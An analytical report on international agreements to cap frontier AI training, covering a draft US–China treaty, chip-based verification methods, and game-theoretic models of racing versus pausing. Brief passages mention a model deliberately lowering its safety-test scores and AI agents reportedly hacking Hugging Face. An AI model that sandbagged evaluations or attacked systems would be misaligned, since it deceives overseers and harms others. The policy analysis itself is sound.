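The leading states may also not want a limit, even if everyone would keep it. Suppose a verified limit is worth 3 to a state, winning the AI race is worth 6, and losing it is worth −2. A state that puts its chance of winning at 70% expects 3.6 from racing, so it refuses the limit. If both rivals are that confident, both refuse, although at least one must be overestimating its chances. If racing also carries some chance of a catastrophe worth −10 to everyone, which the limit would prevent, the confident state should accept the limit once it puts that chance above about 4.4%. Below that, its interests conflict with those of anyone who wants a limit,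 and no inspection system would change its decision.

Views about the danger therefore matter a great deal, and they vary widely. In September 2026 a senior safety researcher at Anthropic, an AI company, put the chance that AI could kill everyone in the next decade at 10%, according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026). Anthropic and OpenAI both said that month that they were slowing development, though Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned that Chinese companies might eventually pull ahead. Trump told reporters that "whoever wins with AI wins" and played down any need to slow down.

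## Proposed limits on frontier AI and how compliance would be checked

Governments are not negotiating a limit on frontier AI, but researchers have drafted one. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out fifteen articles for a treaty led by the United States and China. The researchers, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, want to stop anyone from building superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people at every mental task, until researchers know how to make it safe. They think learning to do so could take decades, and they accept that the political will for such a treaty does not yet exist.

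### What the draft would require

Every country could join, but the United States and China would run the treaty. They would be the founding members of an Executive Council that decides by consensus, and each could veto the decisions of the technical body that does the daily work. The Council could also amend the treaty for all members. This would let it update the rules as the technology changes, but other governments would give up their usual right to reject an amendment. In an emergency, the head of the technical body could immediately tighten the limits for thirty days.

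The main limits apply to training, the process that sets a model's weights. The draft measures the size of a training run by the number of calculations it takes.

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² calculations | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve; only listed methods allowed |
| Above 10²⁴ | Banned, with possible exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars |
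| Further training of models that predate the treaty | Banned above 10²³ |

A cap of 10²⁴ training operations is low. The EU's AI Act presumes serious risk only above ten times that level, and by mid-2025, 50 to 100 models already exceeded the cap. People could keep using those models but could not retrain them on a large scale. Scher and colleagues chose a low number because nobody can predict what a model of a given size will be able to do, and better methods keep making models of the same size more capable.

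Governments would also have to monitor most AI chips. Any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips would have to be kept in a declared building that inspectors can enter. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few hobbyists. That many chips would need about a week to perform 10²² calculations and two years to perform 10²⁴. The draft gives states 120 days to find and register every such cluster, though according to its appendix, the smallest ones are expected to take until the second year.

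The treaty would also restrict some research, because researchers could still find ways to do more with less computing power. The restrictions would cover research on better training methods for general-purpose models, training across scattered sites, and faster or more efficient AI chips. Work on particular uses, such as medical diagnosis, would stay legal. Governments would punish banned research, and American and Chinese officials could interview researchers and place auditors in some organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 researchers, which is few enough to keep track of. But about 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, and a handful of them could work on a completely different approach to AI with ordinary computers.

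Members would not normally sell AI chips or chip-making equipment to countries outside the treaty, although companies there could still rent supervised chips in member countries. As under the Montreal Protocol, countries that stayed out would lose some trade. But the draft goes much further than Montreal. If any country seemed to be building superintelligence, members could sabotage its computers or, as a last resort, bomb its data centres, and the other members would agree not to treat this as aggression. A member could withdraw with twelve months' notice, but it would have to hand over or disable its large clusters and chip-making equipment.

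Scher and colleagues sketch a gradual route to these terms. The United States and China would begin with a joint declaration, including a promise not to be the first to use AI in cyberattacks on targets such as power grids and hospitals. They would then set up secure channels, describe their most consequential AI systems to each other every year, and give notice of large training runs. After that, they would negotiate the caps and test ways of checking them. The incident channel that the two governments announced in September 2026 resembles the proposed secure channels, but it covers incidents, not planned training runs.

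### Why control chips

AI chips are physical objects that few firms can make, so they are easier to track than data and algorithms, which can cross a border in seconds. Nvidia designs most of them. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, has around 90% of the market for making the most advanced processors, and only ASML makes the machines that print their finest patterns. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024), fewer than 20 factories make cutting-edge AI chips. Inspectors could count new chips as they left those factories.

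China and Taiwan complicate the count. China is developing its own supply chain, so it would have to let inspectors in. Taiwan is not a party to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it allows nuclear inspections through an agreement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency. The draft suggests a similar arrangement for chips.

Training a frontier model also takes thousands of chips, usually in large data centres that are hard to hide. A data centre with 100,000 H100s draws about 130 megawatts, and its power lines and cooling equipment are visible in satellite images. Inspectors can't tell by looking at a chip whether it is training a banned model or answering customers' questions, but they can count the chips, which can't be multiplied overnight as germs can.

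### What weakens control over chips

Better algorithms are the main threat to a cap on compute. Scher and Thiergart cite a 2024 estimate that the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability falls to a third each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ calculations to train today would take 10²² in a little over four years. The 16 chips that now need two years to train it would then need a week, and nobody would have to approve the run. Progress could speed up as AI takes over more of the research. It can also come in jumps, as with the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which was worth about two years of ordinary progress.

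A state could also spread a training run over many smaller sites. Google trained early versions of its Gemini models across several data centres, and researchers are finding ways to train over slower connections. Scher and Thiergart therefore think inspectors may have to watch sites with only hundreds or a few thousand chips.

Nobody tracked all the chips that companies have already sold, and Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. Older chips make up a shrinking share of the world's computing power as factories produce more and better ones. But cheating takes a certain number of chips, whatever their share of the total, and 10,000 hidden H100s could perform 10²⁴ calculations in just over a day.

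A cap on training also does little about models that already exist. The OpenAI agents that hacked Hugging Face in July 2026 ran on models the company had already trained, and the draft is mostly designed to let such models keep running. In 2025, Scher and colleagues judged that running existing models did not obviously bring superintelligence much closer, but warned that once models could do much of the work of AI research, governments would have to control their use as well as their training. Models have improved a great deal since then, so a treaty signed now would probably need both kinds of control.

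### Methods of checking

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into two tasks. Inspectors must check that declared chips are doing only what their owners say, and that nobody has a large stock of undeclared ones. The table gives Scher and Thiergart's November 2024 estimates of how long the main methods would take to design and introduce. They had low confidence in most of these estimates, which assume that governments would act as urgently as the United States did after the attacks of 11 September 2001.

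| Method | Detects | Misses | Intrusiveness | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry | Declared chips that go missing | Chips that nobody declared | Low: owners, locations and numbers | Under 1 year |
| Inspections to count chips | False declarations | Undeclared sites; what the chips are doing | High: foreigners inside data centres | Under 1 year |
| Satellites and power monitoring | Large data centres, including those under construction | Small sites; whether a data centre is used for AI | Low: mostly visible from outside | Under 1 year for satellites |
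| Location tracking on chips | Chips that have moved | Older chips without secure tracking | Low: approximate location | 2–4 years |
| Sealed monitoring devices on chips | Banned uses of a chip | Chips without the device; hidden flaws in it | Low if the device reports only violations | 2–5 years |
| Re-running declared work | False accounts of what chips did | Work on undeclared chips | High: needs code and weights | 1–5 years |
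| Whistleblowers and interviews | Almost any violation | Small projects with loyal staff | Medium: staff may reveal other secrets | Under 1 year |

Smaller hidden data centres are harder to find. Scher and Thiergart thought a search might work for sites with more than 50,000 chips. A year later, Scher and colleagues thought intelligence agencies could probably find sites with around 10,000 chips, but were unsure about sites with 1,000. A data centre may also look like another industrial building in satellite images, so inspectors might have to visit aluminium smelters, which use similar amounts of power. Since even 1,000 H100 chips could reach the draft's cap in twelve days, governments would have to rely mainly on sales records and on tracking chips from the factory.

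The draft also allows inspections of suspicious sites, with access within 24 hours and up to twenty inspections a year in each country. But the Council must approve each inspection by consensus, so the United States and China could each veto inspections on their own territory. The other country would then have to rely on its own intelligence agencies, which both would be expected to use under the draft anyway.

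At declared sites, inspectors would need to check what the chips are computing. The operator of a training run would keep the data, the settings and copies of the model saved during training. Inspectors would choose a short stretch of the run, repeat it from one saved copy and check whether the result matched the next. This takes far less computing power than the full run, but it requires a data centre that both governments trust not to leak secrets.

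The operator must also show that its chips had no time for anything else. A data centre with 10,000 H100s provides 300,000 chip-days in a month. About 11,700 chip-days are enough to reach the draft's cap, so the operator has to account for more than 96% of the total to rule out a hidden run of that size. With 100,000 chips, it has to account for 99.6%. Chips also often repeat calculations to save memory, so a run that the operator declares as 10²⁵ calculations might really involve 1.5 × 10²⁵. A cheat who could disguise other work as repetition could fit five training runs at the cap into that gap.

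A cruder method does not require access to code. Chips that train a model together have to exchange large amounts of data, while chips that answer written questions can work in small groups. To hinder training, inspectors could divide chips into groups of about 128, with fast connections within each group and slow ones to everything else. Scher and Thiergart thought governments could introduce this in under a year. It would hinder some legitimate work with images and video, and better methods of training over slow connections could defeat it. Measuring each chip's power use would be less disruptive, but a state could hide training by doing it more slowly, so that the power use looked like that of chips running a finished model.

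Hardware could eventually replace some inspections. A chip could show roughly where it is by how quickly it answers signals from servers in known places. It would sign its answers with a secret key, but anyone who extracted the key could make the chip appear to be somewhere else. A sealed device next to the chip could check what it was computing and destroy the chip if someone tampered with the case. Each government would need to be sure the other had not built in a secret way to bypass the device. In 2025, Scher and colleagues knew of no significant progress on secure chips of this kind and still expected them to take two to five years.

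Such devices could ease the trade-off between transparency and security that Coe and Vaynman describe, because they could let inspectors check compliance without seeing an operator's code or weights. Most of the methods that are ready soonest lack this advantage. For example, inspectors could start reading code without new technology, but governments may come to guard their models as closely as they guard the locations of their nuclear weapons.

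Whistleblower programmes are also available now. Baker and colleagues call them relatively simple but say their effectiveness is unclear, because it depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. Quite a few people would know about a secret data centre, which needs builders, electricians and technicians as well as researchers, but a secret project on algorithms might need only a few people. The draft promises asylum to informants and their families, but this helps only those who can leave the country.

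Baker and colleagues conclude that governments could eventually have six largely independent ways to verify an agreement, three based on technology and three on people. But until there is much more research, a determined state could probably get around the technical ones. Their study also covers only the use of thousands of chips for several months. By the draft's figures, 2,000 H100s running for two months could perform about 10²⁵ calculations, ten times its cap. The methods therefore suit a looser limit, near the level in the EU's law, better than the one Scher and colleagues want.

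Instead of capping compute, governments could require safety tests. They might agree, for example, that before releasing a model widely, companies must test whether it would help people make weapons of mass destruction. Inspectors would need to know that the released model was the one the company had tested. A chip could produce a digital fingerprint of the model's weights at testing and again at release, and inspectors could compare the two. Scher and Thiergart thought this method would take one to four years to make ready. A bigger problem is that the test results could be misleading, because a developer, or even the model, could deliberately lower the scores to hide what the model can do.

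### How a limit would end

Most people who propose a cap want it to be temporary, but older treaties offer little guidance on when to lift it. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) examined agreements on nuclear and biological weapons, warships, climate change and the ozone layer, and found that none has criteria for when it should end. Their provisions mostly cover how a country can leave.

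Scher and colleagues suggest some conditions for lifting their caps, including a record of solving AI safety problems over several years and a consensus that the solutions work. Such conditions are hard to turn into a test that governments would accept. Governments could wait for a period without serious AI incidents, but a state that wanted to keep the caps could cause an incident. A period without incidents under the caps would also be weak evidence that AI would be safe without them. A council of experts could decide instead, but governments might weigh unemployment against the risk of extinction differently and refuse to be bound by the council's decision.

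Finke therefore recommends a cap that lasts five years. During that time, a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the cap. These would have to cover AI that escapes human control, catastrophic misuse and social upheaval. If governments could not agree on the conditions, they could extend the cap by two years or let it end.

If Fearon's model is right, a five-year cap should be easier to negotiate than a permanent one. But if extending it requires everyone's agreement, one government can end the cap by refusing. The WTO's ban on digital duties lapsed in this way in March 2026. The draft by Scher and colleagues, by contrast, has no end date, so either the United States or China could keep its caps in place indefinitely by refusing to change them.

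The two proposals also differ on withdrawal. Finke would require only four months' notice, because he is worried about countries outside the agreement. If one of them bought enough chips to catch up, members would need to be free to respond before it finished its data centre, and the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months. If no outsider had a realistic chance of building frontier AI, he would leave out the withdrawal clause. Scher and colleagues are more worried about the member that leaves, so they would require it to give twelve months' notice and surrender its chips. A country that left with 100,000 H100s could reach their cap within three hours, and growing stocks of chips would shorten that time.

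### Objections to a cap

The most obvious drawback is losing the benefits of better AI. Scher and colleagues accept that their treaty would sacrifice some benefits and hurt industry and financial markets. But they argue that people could keep using today's models, that work on particular applications could continue, and that even a 10% chance of human extinction would justify these losses. In a 2023 survey they cite, 38% of researchers at leading AI conferences put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 10% or more if AI came to outperform people at every task. Most therefore thought it was lower. A government that thought the chance was one in a thousand and expected AI to produce new medicines could reasonably refuse to wait for decades.

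A government might also prefer a short pause. Some AI companies hope to have AI do most of the safety research, which could make a long halt unnecessary. Scher and colleagues doubt this, because an AI capable of doing that research might itself be unsafe to rely on. They concede that a pause of about five years might reduce the risk substantially, but don't think governments should count on that being enough.

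Other countries could object that the treaty would entrench the two leaders. A French or Indian company would need permission from American and Chinese inspectors to train a model a hundredth of the size at which EU law presumes serious risk. Scher and colleagues reply that no treaty can work without the United States and China, that a small Council can act quickly, and that it could later admit others. They also expect members to gain security and access to computing power. These reasons support giving the two leaders a large say, but they don't obviously justify letting them amend the treaty without asking anyone else. The draft has no equivalent of the fund that paid developing countries to give up CFCs, though its plan for the earlier stages mentions sharing resources.

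Inspections could also help governments steal secrets or control their own citizens. Baker and colleagues would limit checks to large-scale computing, use methods that keep code and data confidential, and require several parties to approve any remote shutdown of chips. Scher and colleagues add that without a treaty, between one and ten people might end up controlling superintelligence, which would threaten freedom more than inspections would. That risk arises only if someone would build superintelligence without a treaty and manage to control it. A government could misuse bans on publication and lists of AI researchers much sooner, and foreign inspectors looking for hidden chips would have little reason to stop that misuse.

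## Whether rival states would keep to a limit on AI

Inspections can reveal cheating, but whether a state cheats depends on what it stands to gain. A common argument against pausing AI development is that if one country stops, its rival will build superintelligence anyway. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, disputes this. A small example shows when the argument against pausing is right.

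Suppose two states are equally good at AI. Winning a race is worth 1 to a state, parity is worth 0.5 and losing is worth 0. If either state races, there is a 15% chance of a catastrophe that lowers both states' payoffs by C. If both race, each has an even chance of winning. The table gives the first state's expected payoff for a smaller and a larger catastrophe.

| First state | Second state | C = 1 | C = 4 |
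|---|---|---|---|
| Pauses | Pauses | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Races | Pauses | 0.7 | 0.25 |
| Races | Races | 0.275 | −0.175 |
| Pauses | Races | −0.15 | −0.6 |

If the second state pauses, the first gets 0.85 − 0.15C from racing and 0.5 from pausing. Racing is therefore better only if C is below about 2.3, in which case the two states face a prisoner's dilemma. If C is higher, they face an assurance game, in which each prefers to pause as long as the other does.

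But mutual racing is still an equilibrium, however large C is. If the second state races, the first cannot prevent the catastrophe by stopping and would lose the race, so it is 0.425 better off racing too. A larger C only reduces how confident a state must be that its rival will pause before it will pause itself. The required confidence falls from 63% when C is 4 to 27% when C is 10. These numbers are only illustrative, since nobody knows the real payoffs.

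### Four strategic situations

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) analyses a more general version of this game. Its model has four variables: how far one state is ahead, how much the winner gains over the loser, how much harm an uncontrolled superintelligence would cause, and how uncertain the technology is. The model also uses a 15% risk for racing, based on surveys of AI researchers. In the model, a state that pauses still develops AI, but slowly and with maximum safety, so it can still win.

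They find four situations. In "Preemption", both states race. In "Trust", it is stable for both to race or for both to pause, as in the assurance game. In "Safe Harmony", both pause. In "Subversion", the leader pauses while the state behind it races. The table shows the boundaries their formulas give between these situations for two equally capable states, with the harm from a catastrophe measured in multiples of the value of winning safely.

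| Conditions | Both race | Either outcome is stable | Both pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winner takes all, little uncertainty | Below 1.6 | 1.6 to 8.9 | Above 8.9 |
| Winner takes all, more uncertainty | Below 0.8 | 0.8 to 2.2 | Above 2.2 |
| Loser gets 30% of the winner's value, little uncertainty | Below 0.8 | 0.8 to 5.9 | Above 5.9 |

Rival states are more likely to keep to a limit on AI when they can't be confident that cutting corners on safety would win them the race. Sharing the gains also helps, because it makes losing less frightening.

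Subversion arises when one state is clearly ahead. This can happen if the winner takes all, there is little uncertainty, and the leader would win 88% of the time if both states took the same approach. If the harm from a catastrophe is then between about 1.4 and 3.6, the leader pauses whatever its rival does, but the rival races because cutting corners is its best chance of overtaking. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports a similar result from a simplified race, in which falling behind led to less safe development.

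### Beliefs about the danger

Governments can't observe the danger directly, so they have to act on their estimates of it. In the first example, with C at 4, a government whose rival has paused will race if it puts the chance of catastrophe below 10% and pause if it puts the chance higher. Suppose one government's estimate is 8% and the other's is 12%. The first will race, so the second will race too, even though it would have preferred a mutual pause. A mutual pause therefore requires both states to think the danger is high, and each to know that the other thinks so.

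Roussel and colleagues argue that governments increasingly see the danger. They cite public statements by researchers, opinion polls, the Bletchley Park summit and the safety institutes that several governments then created. Most of this evidence dates from 2023 and 2024, before summit declarations moved away from catastrophic risk. Two of the paper's seven authors work for the Future of Life Institute, which organised a prominent call for a pause in 2023.

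*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) reports that other heads of American AI firms supported Dario Amodei's call in September 2026 to slow AI development. More than 1,300 computer scientists also asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools this would require. But *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) suggests that government officials might tolerate a risk above 10% of losing control of AI if the alternative was to fall behind a rival.

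### Why a pause gets harder to keep

Even a pause that both states want at first may not last. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause between a leader and a follower six months behind. The follower advances through its own research and through diffusion, or learning from what the leader has already done. Diffusion closes about 11% of the gap each month and at first provides 81% of the follower's progress.

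If only the leader stops, the follower has less and less to learn from it as the gap closes. In a simplified version with research at a constant speed, catching up takes

ln(1 + δG/a)/δ months,

where G is the gap, δ is the share of it that diffusion closes each month, and a is the monthly progress from the follower's own research. If diffusion initially contributes about four times as much as research, catching up takes twice as long as the original lead. Gan's follower therefore needs 12 months to close a six-month gap.

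Now suppose both countries stop improving their models but keep adding chips. The gap between their models stays the same, but the later the follower secretly restarts, the more computing power it has and the sooner it reaches the leader's level. It would need 12 months if it restarted at the beginning of the pause, 8.6 months after a year and 5.7 months after two years. The leader's response window is that catch-up time minus any time it needs to react.

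Gan then asks how much monitoring would deter the follower. Each country gets 2.5 if both pause and 1 if both race. A country that breaks out secretly gets 3.2 if its rival doesn't find out in time, and 1 if the rival does and restarts its own programme. If inspectors discover a breakout at an average rate of m per month, they have a 1 − e^(−mw) chance of doing so within a window of w months. Pausing is at least as good as cheating when

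2.5 ≥ 1 + 2.2e^(−mw),

which requires mw to be at least 0.38. That is only a 32% chance of discovery. But monitoring costs each country 27m, and a pause is worth only 1.5 more to each of them than a race, so neither will pay for a rate above 0.056 per month. At that rate the window has to be at least 6.9 months long, and it becomes shorter than that after month 18.9.

| Change to the model | Last month in which both countries would cooperate |
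|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Both countries do the same safety research during the pause | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| The leader needs two months to respond | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months instead of six | 10.9 |
| The follower has as much computing power as the leader | Never |

Matched safety research helps because it makes the pause safer, and so more valuable to both countries. If monitoring costs half as much, cooperation still holds at month 31.8 of the planned 36-month pause. The model no longer applies after that point, because the pause would end before a country that cheated could catch up.

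The dates in this table depend on Gan's assumptions about the payoffs, the monitoring cost and the follower's rate of progress, so they are not forecasts. Some of the assumptions come from a scenario by a forecasting group, the AI Futures Project. The monitoring cost covers only resources and leaves out what inspections might reveal to a rival, which Coe and Vaynman consider the main obstacle to arms control. Including this risk of exposure would probably bring the dates forward, and if it doubled the total monitoring cost, there would be no agreement.

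A 32% chance of discovery might not satisfy a government either. It is enough to make cheating unprofitable on average, but a state that cheated would still go undetected about two times in three. Raising the chance to 90% at the start of the pause would take more than three times as much monitoring as either country would pay for.

Deterrence also depends on the leader being willing to race again. A more dangerous race makes a pause more valuable, but it also makes the threat to resume racing harder to believe. In Gan's model, a leader that uncovers a breakout resumes racing because racing is worth 1 to it and waiting only 0.6. But when Gan uses the much higher risks from the AI Futures Project's scenario, in which a race ends in catastrophe 80% of the time, the leader would rather keep waiting. The follower knows this, so no amount of monitoring deters it. Cooperation becomes possible only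 in month 6.1, once safety research has made a race less dangerous, and it ends in month 10.4.

The window shrinks in this model because countries keep adding chips, so a treaty that froze their chip stocks would largely stop it from shrinking. Better algorithms could still shorten the window if researchers kept finding them during the freeze.

### Why some models find that states will race

Tan (2025) concludes in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* that racing to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can replace people in most or all important work, is the only rational choice, however terrible the catastrophe. Suppose deploying AGI costs 1 and has a 60% chance of being safe. If it is safe, the first country to deploy it gains 10 and the second gains nothing. If it is unsafe, both lose 20. Deploying first is then worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 − 1, or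 −3, while letting the rival deploy first is worth −8. If both instead lost 200 in a catastrophe, both figures would fall by 72, and deploying first would still be better by 5.

Both countries would be better off if neither deployed, but Tan assumes that the rival will deploy anyway. The result is the same as in the first example when the second state races. This result does not show that a state would race against a rival it could trust to pause.

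*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models countries' choice between caution and acceleration before a race begins. Let A be the value of developing AGI first, B the value of coming second, and x a cautious country's chance of coming first against a rival that accelerates. A country that accelerates alone gains (0.5 − x)(A − B) but risks a catastrophe with an expected loss of c. If the gain is larger than c, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If it is smaller, mutual caution is an equilibrium, as is mutual acceleration.

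Much of the disagreement is therefore about how large the gains and dangers of racing are. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) assumes that the dangers outweigh the prize, so it treats the race as an assurance game. Dasdan (2026), in *The Tragedy of Productivity*, argues that racing is the only equilibrium if it is the better choice whatever others do, but that condition assumes most of what is in dispute. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, finds that the United States and China would sabotage each other in a basic version of the game. Adding powerful new weapons and pre-emptive strikes to the game makes matters worse, while adding cumulative risks that threaten everyone could make cooperation possible.

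The models also differ on whether a state can reduce the danger by stopping alone. In Tan's model it can't. Fudenberg and Koh's model is about firms but may also apply to the United States and China. In it, the danger depends on how far the most advanced developer is ahead of safety research, so a leader can reduce the danger by pausing until safety research or a rival catches up. When the risk is low, racing is an equilibrium but this kind of pacing is not. At intermediate levels both are equilibria, and when the risk is high only pacing is.

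In the first example, if the chance of catastrophe were 15% with both states racing but 10% with only one racing, a state would stop once C exceeded 8.5, even if its rival kept racing. The leading state can probably reduce the danger more by stopping than the follower can, because its models are more powerful and the follower learns from them.

The threat of future retaliation can sustain cooperation, but it helps less than usual in the repeated version of the game by Abraham and colleagues, because AGI could arrive in any round and end the game. Suppose the temptation to accelerate, after subtracting the expected loss from catastrophe, is worth 1. If each country commits to one strategy until AGI arrives, and there is a 10% chance of AGI each year, caution has to be worth at least 0.11 more than accelerating in each year before then. If the chance is 50%, it has to be worth at least 1 more.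 An agreement is therefore easier to sustain while governments think AGI is a long way off.

Transparency helps in most of these models, with some qualifications. Fudenberg and Koh find that pacing is harder to sustain when developers can hide their latest systems, because a cheat can build a larger lead before anyone responds. In *Racing to Ruin* (2026), firms facing a high risk want to stop only if their rivals do. If they can't observe each other well, they end up in a war of attrition, each waiting for the other to stop first, much as states do in Fearon's bargaining model. Tan agrees that monitoring calms a race in its early stages. Near the end, however, the state that is behind may learn from monitoring that it is about to lose, and may then deploy an unsafe system in desperation. This could be a problem when governments lift a cap and their programmes start advancing again.

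*Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that one country's decision to race makes its rivals more likely to race. Models that treat rivals' choices as fixed leave out this drawback.

### Other countries and companies

A real agreement would involve more than two players. Suppose each rival has a 90% chance of keeping to a pause, independently of the others. A state with one rival can be 90% sure that the pause will hold, but a state with five can be only 59% sure, below the 63% it needed in the first example when C was 4. Roussel and colleagues also expect additional players to make a pause less stable. Restricting trade with countries that stay out could help, as it did under the Montreal Protocol. It also helps that few other countries could train a frontier model today.

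Companies build the models, which makes it harder for states to keep to a limit. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), a companion to Gan's paper, describes a result by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues that splitting an industry among more firms shifts its resources towards speed. A company might also break a limit that its government wanted to keep, as Chinese foam makers did with CFC-11, and rival governments might not believe that it acted alone. Chinese military researchers have linked Google DeepMind's abilities to the power of the American state, according to a study cited in *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026).

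Regulating only one's own companies can backfire. Gan models a monthly ceiling on the risk from the leading country's companies while the follower races without one. The ceiling lowers the chance that the leader causes a catastrophe from 75% to 65% if the follower is ignored, but it raises the chance of a catastrophe from either country from 80% to 97%. It slows the leader late in the race, when AI is most dangerous, and gives the follower time to build equally powerful systems without similar controls.

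### Elections and side payments

Governments don't have the fixed preferences that these models give them. Roussel and colleagues note that American presidents face an election every four years, which can favour short-term decisions over the country's longer-term interests. Patell and Guest, who study how the United States could reassure its rivals, point out that a sincere promise may not outlast the officials who made it. They also doubt that voters would punish a leader for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary if their country seemed to benefit. China would therefore have to consider how the next American president might act, and the United States whether China's leaders might change their minds.

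Side payments could make a limit more attractive to the state that expects to lose a race. In the example based on Tan's model, a country would no longer want to deploy first if the second country were sure to receive at least 42% of the winner's gains. Tan suggests a treaty that shares the profits from AGI. But the winner would have to pay that share after becoming much more powerful than the country it had promised to pay. Patell and Guest expect so large a shift of power to weaken almost any promise, because the penalties for breaking it may then look trivial.

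Providing compensation in advance avoids this problem, but its form matters. In Gan's model, a follower with as much computing power as the leader needs only 4.4 months to catch up, instead of 12, so giving China the chips it wants would make cheating more tempting and require about 2.7 times as much monitoring to deter it. Money, medicines or supervised access to computing power in another country would shorten the catch-up time less, though China might not accept them as a substitute for its own chips.
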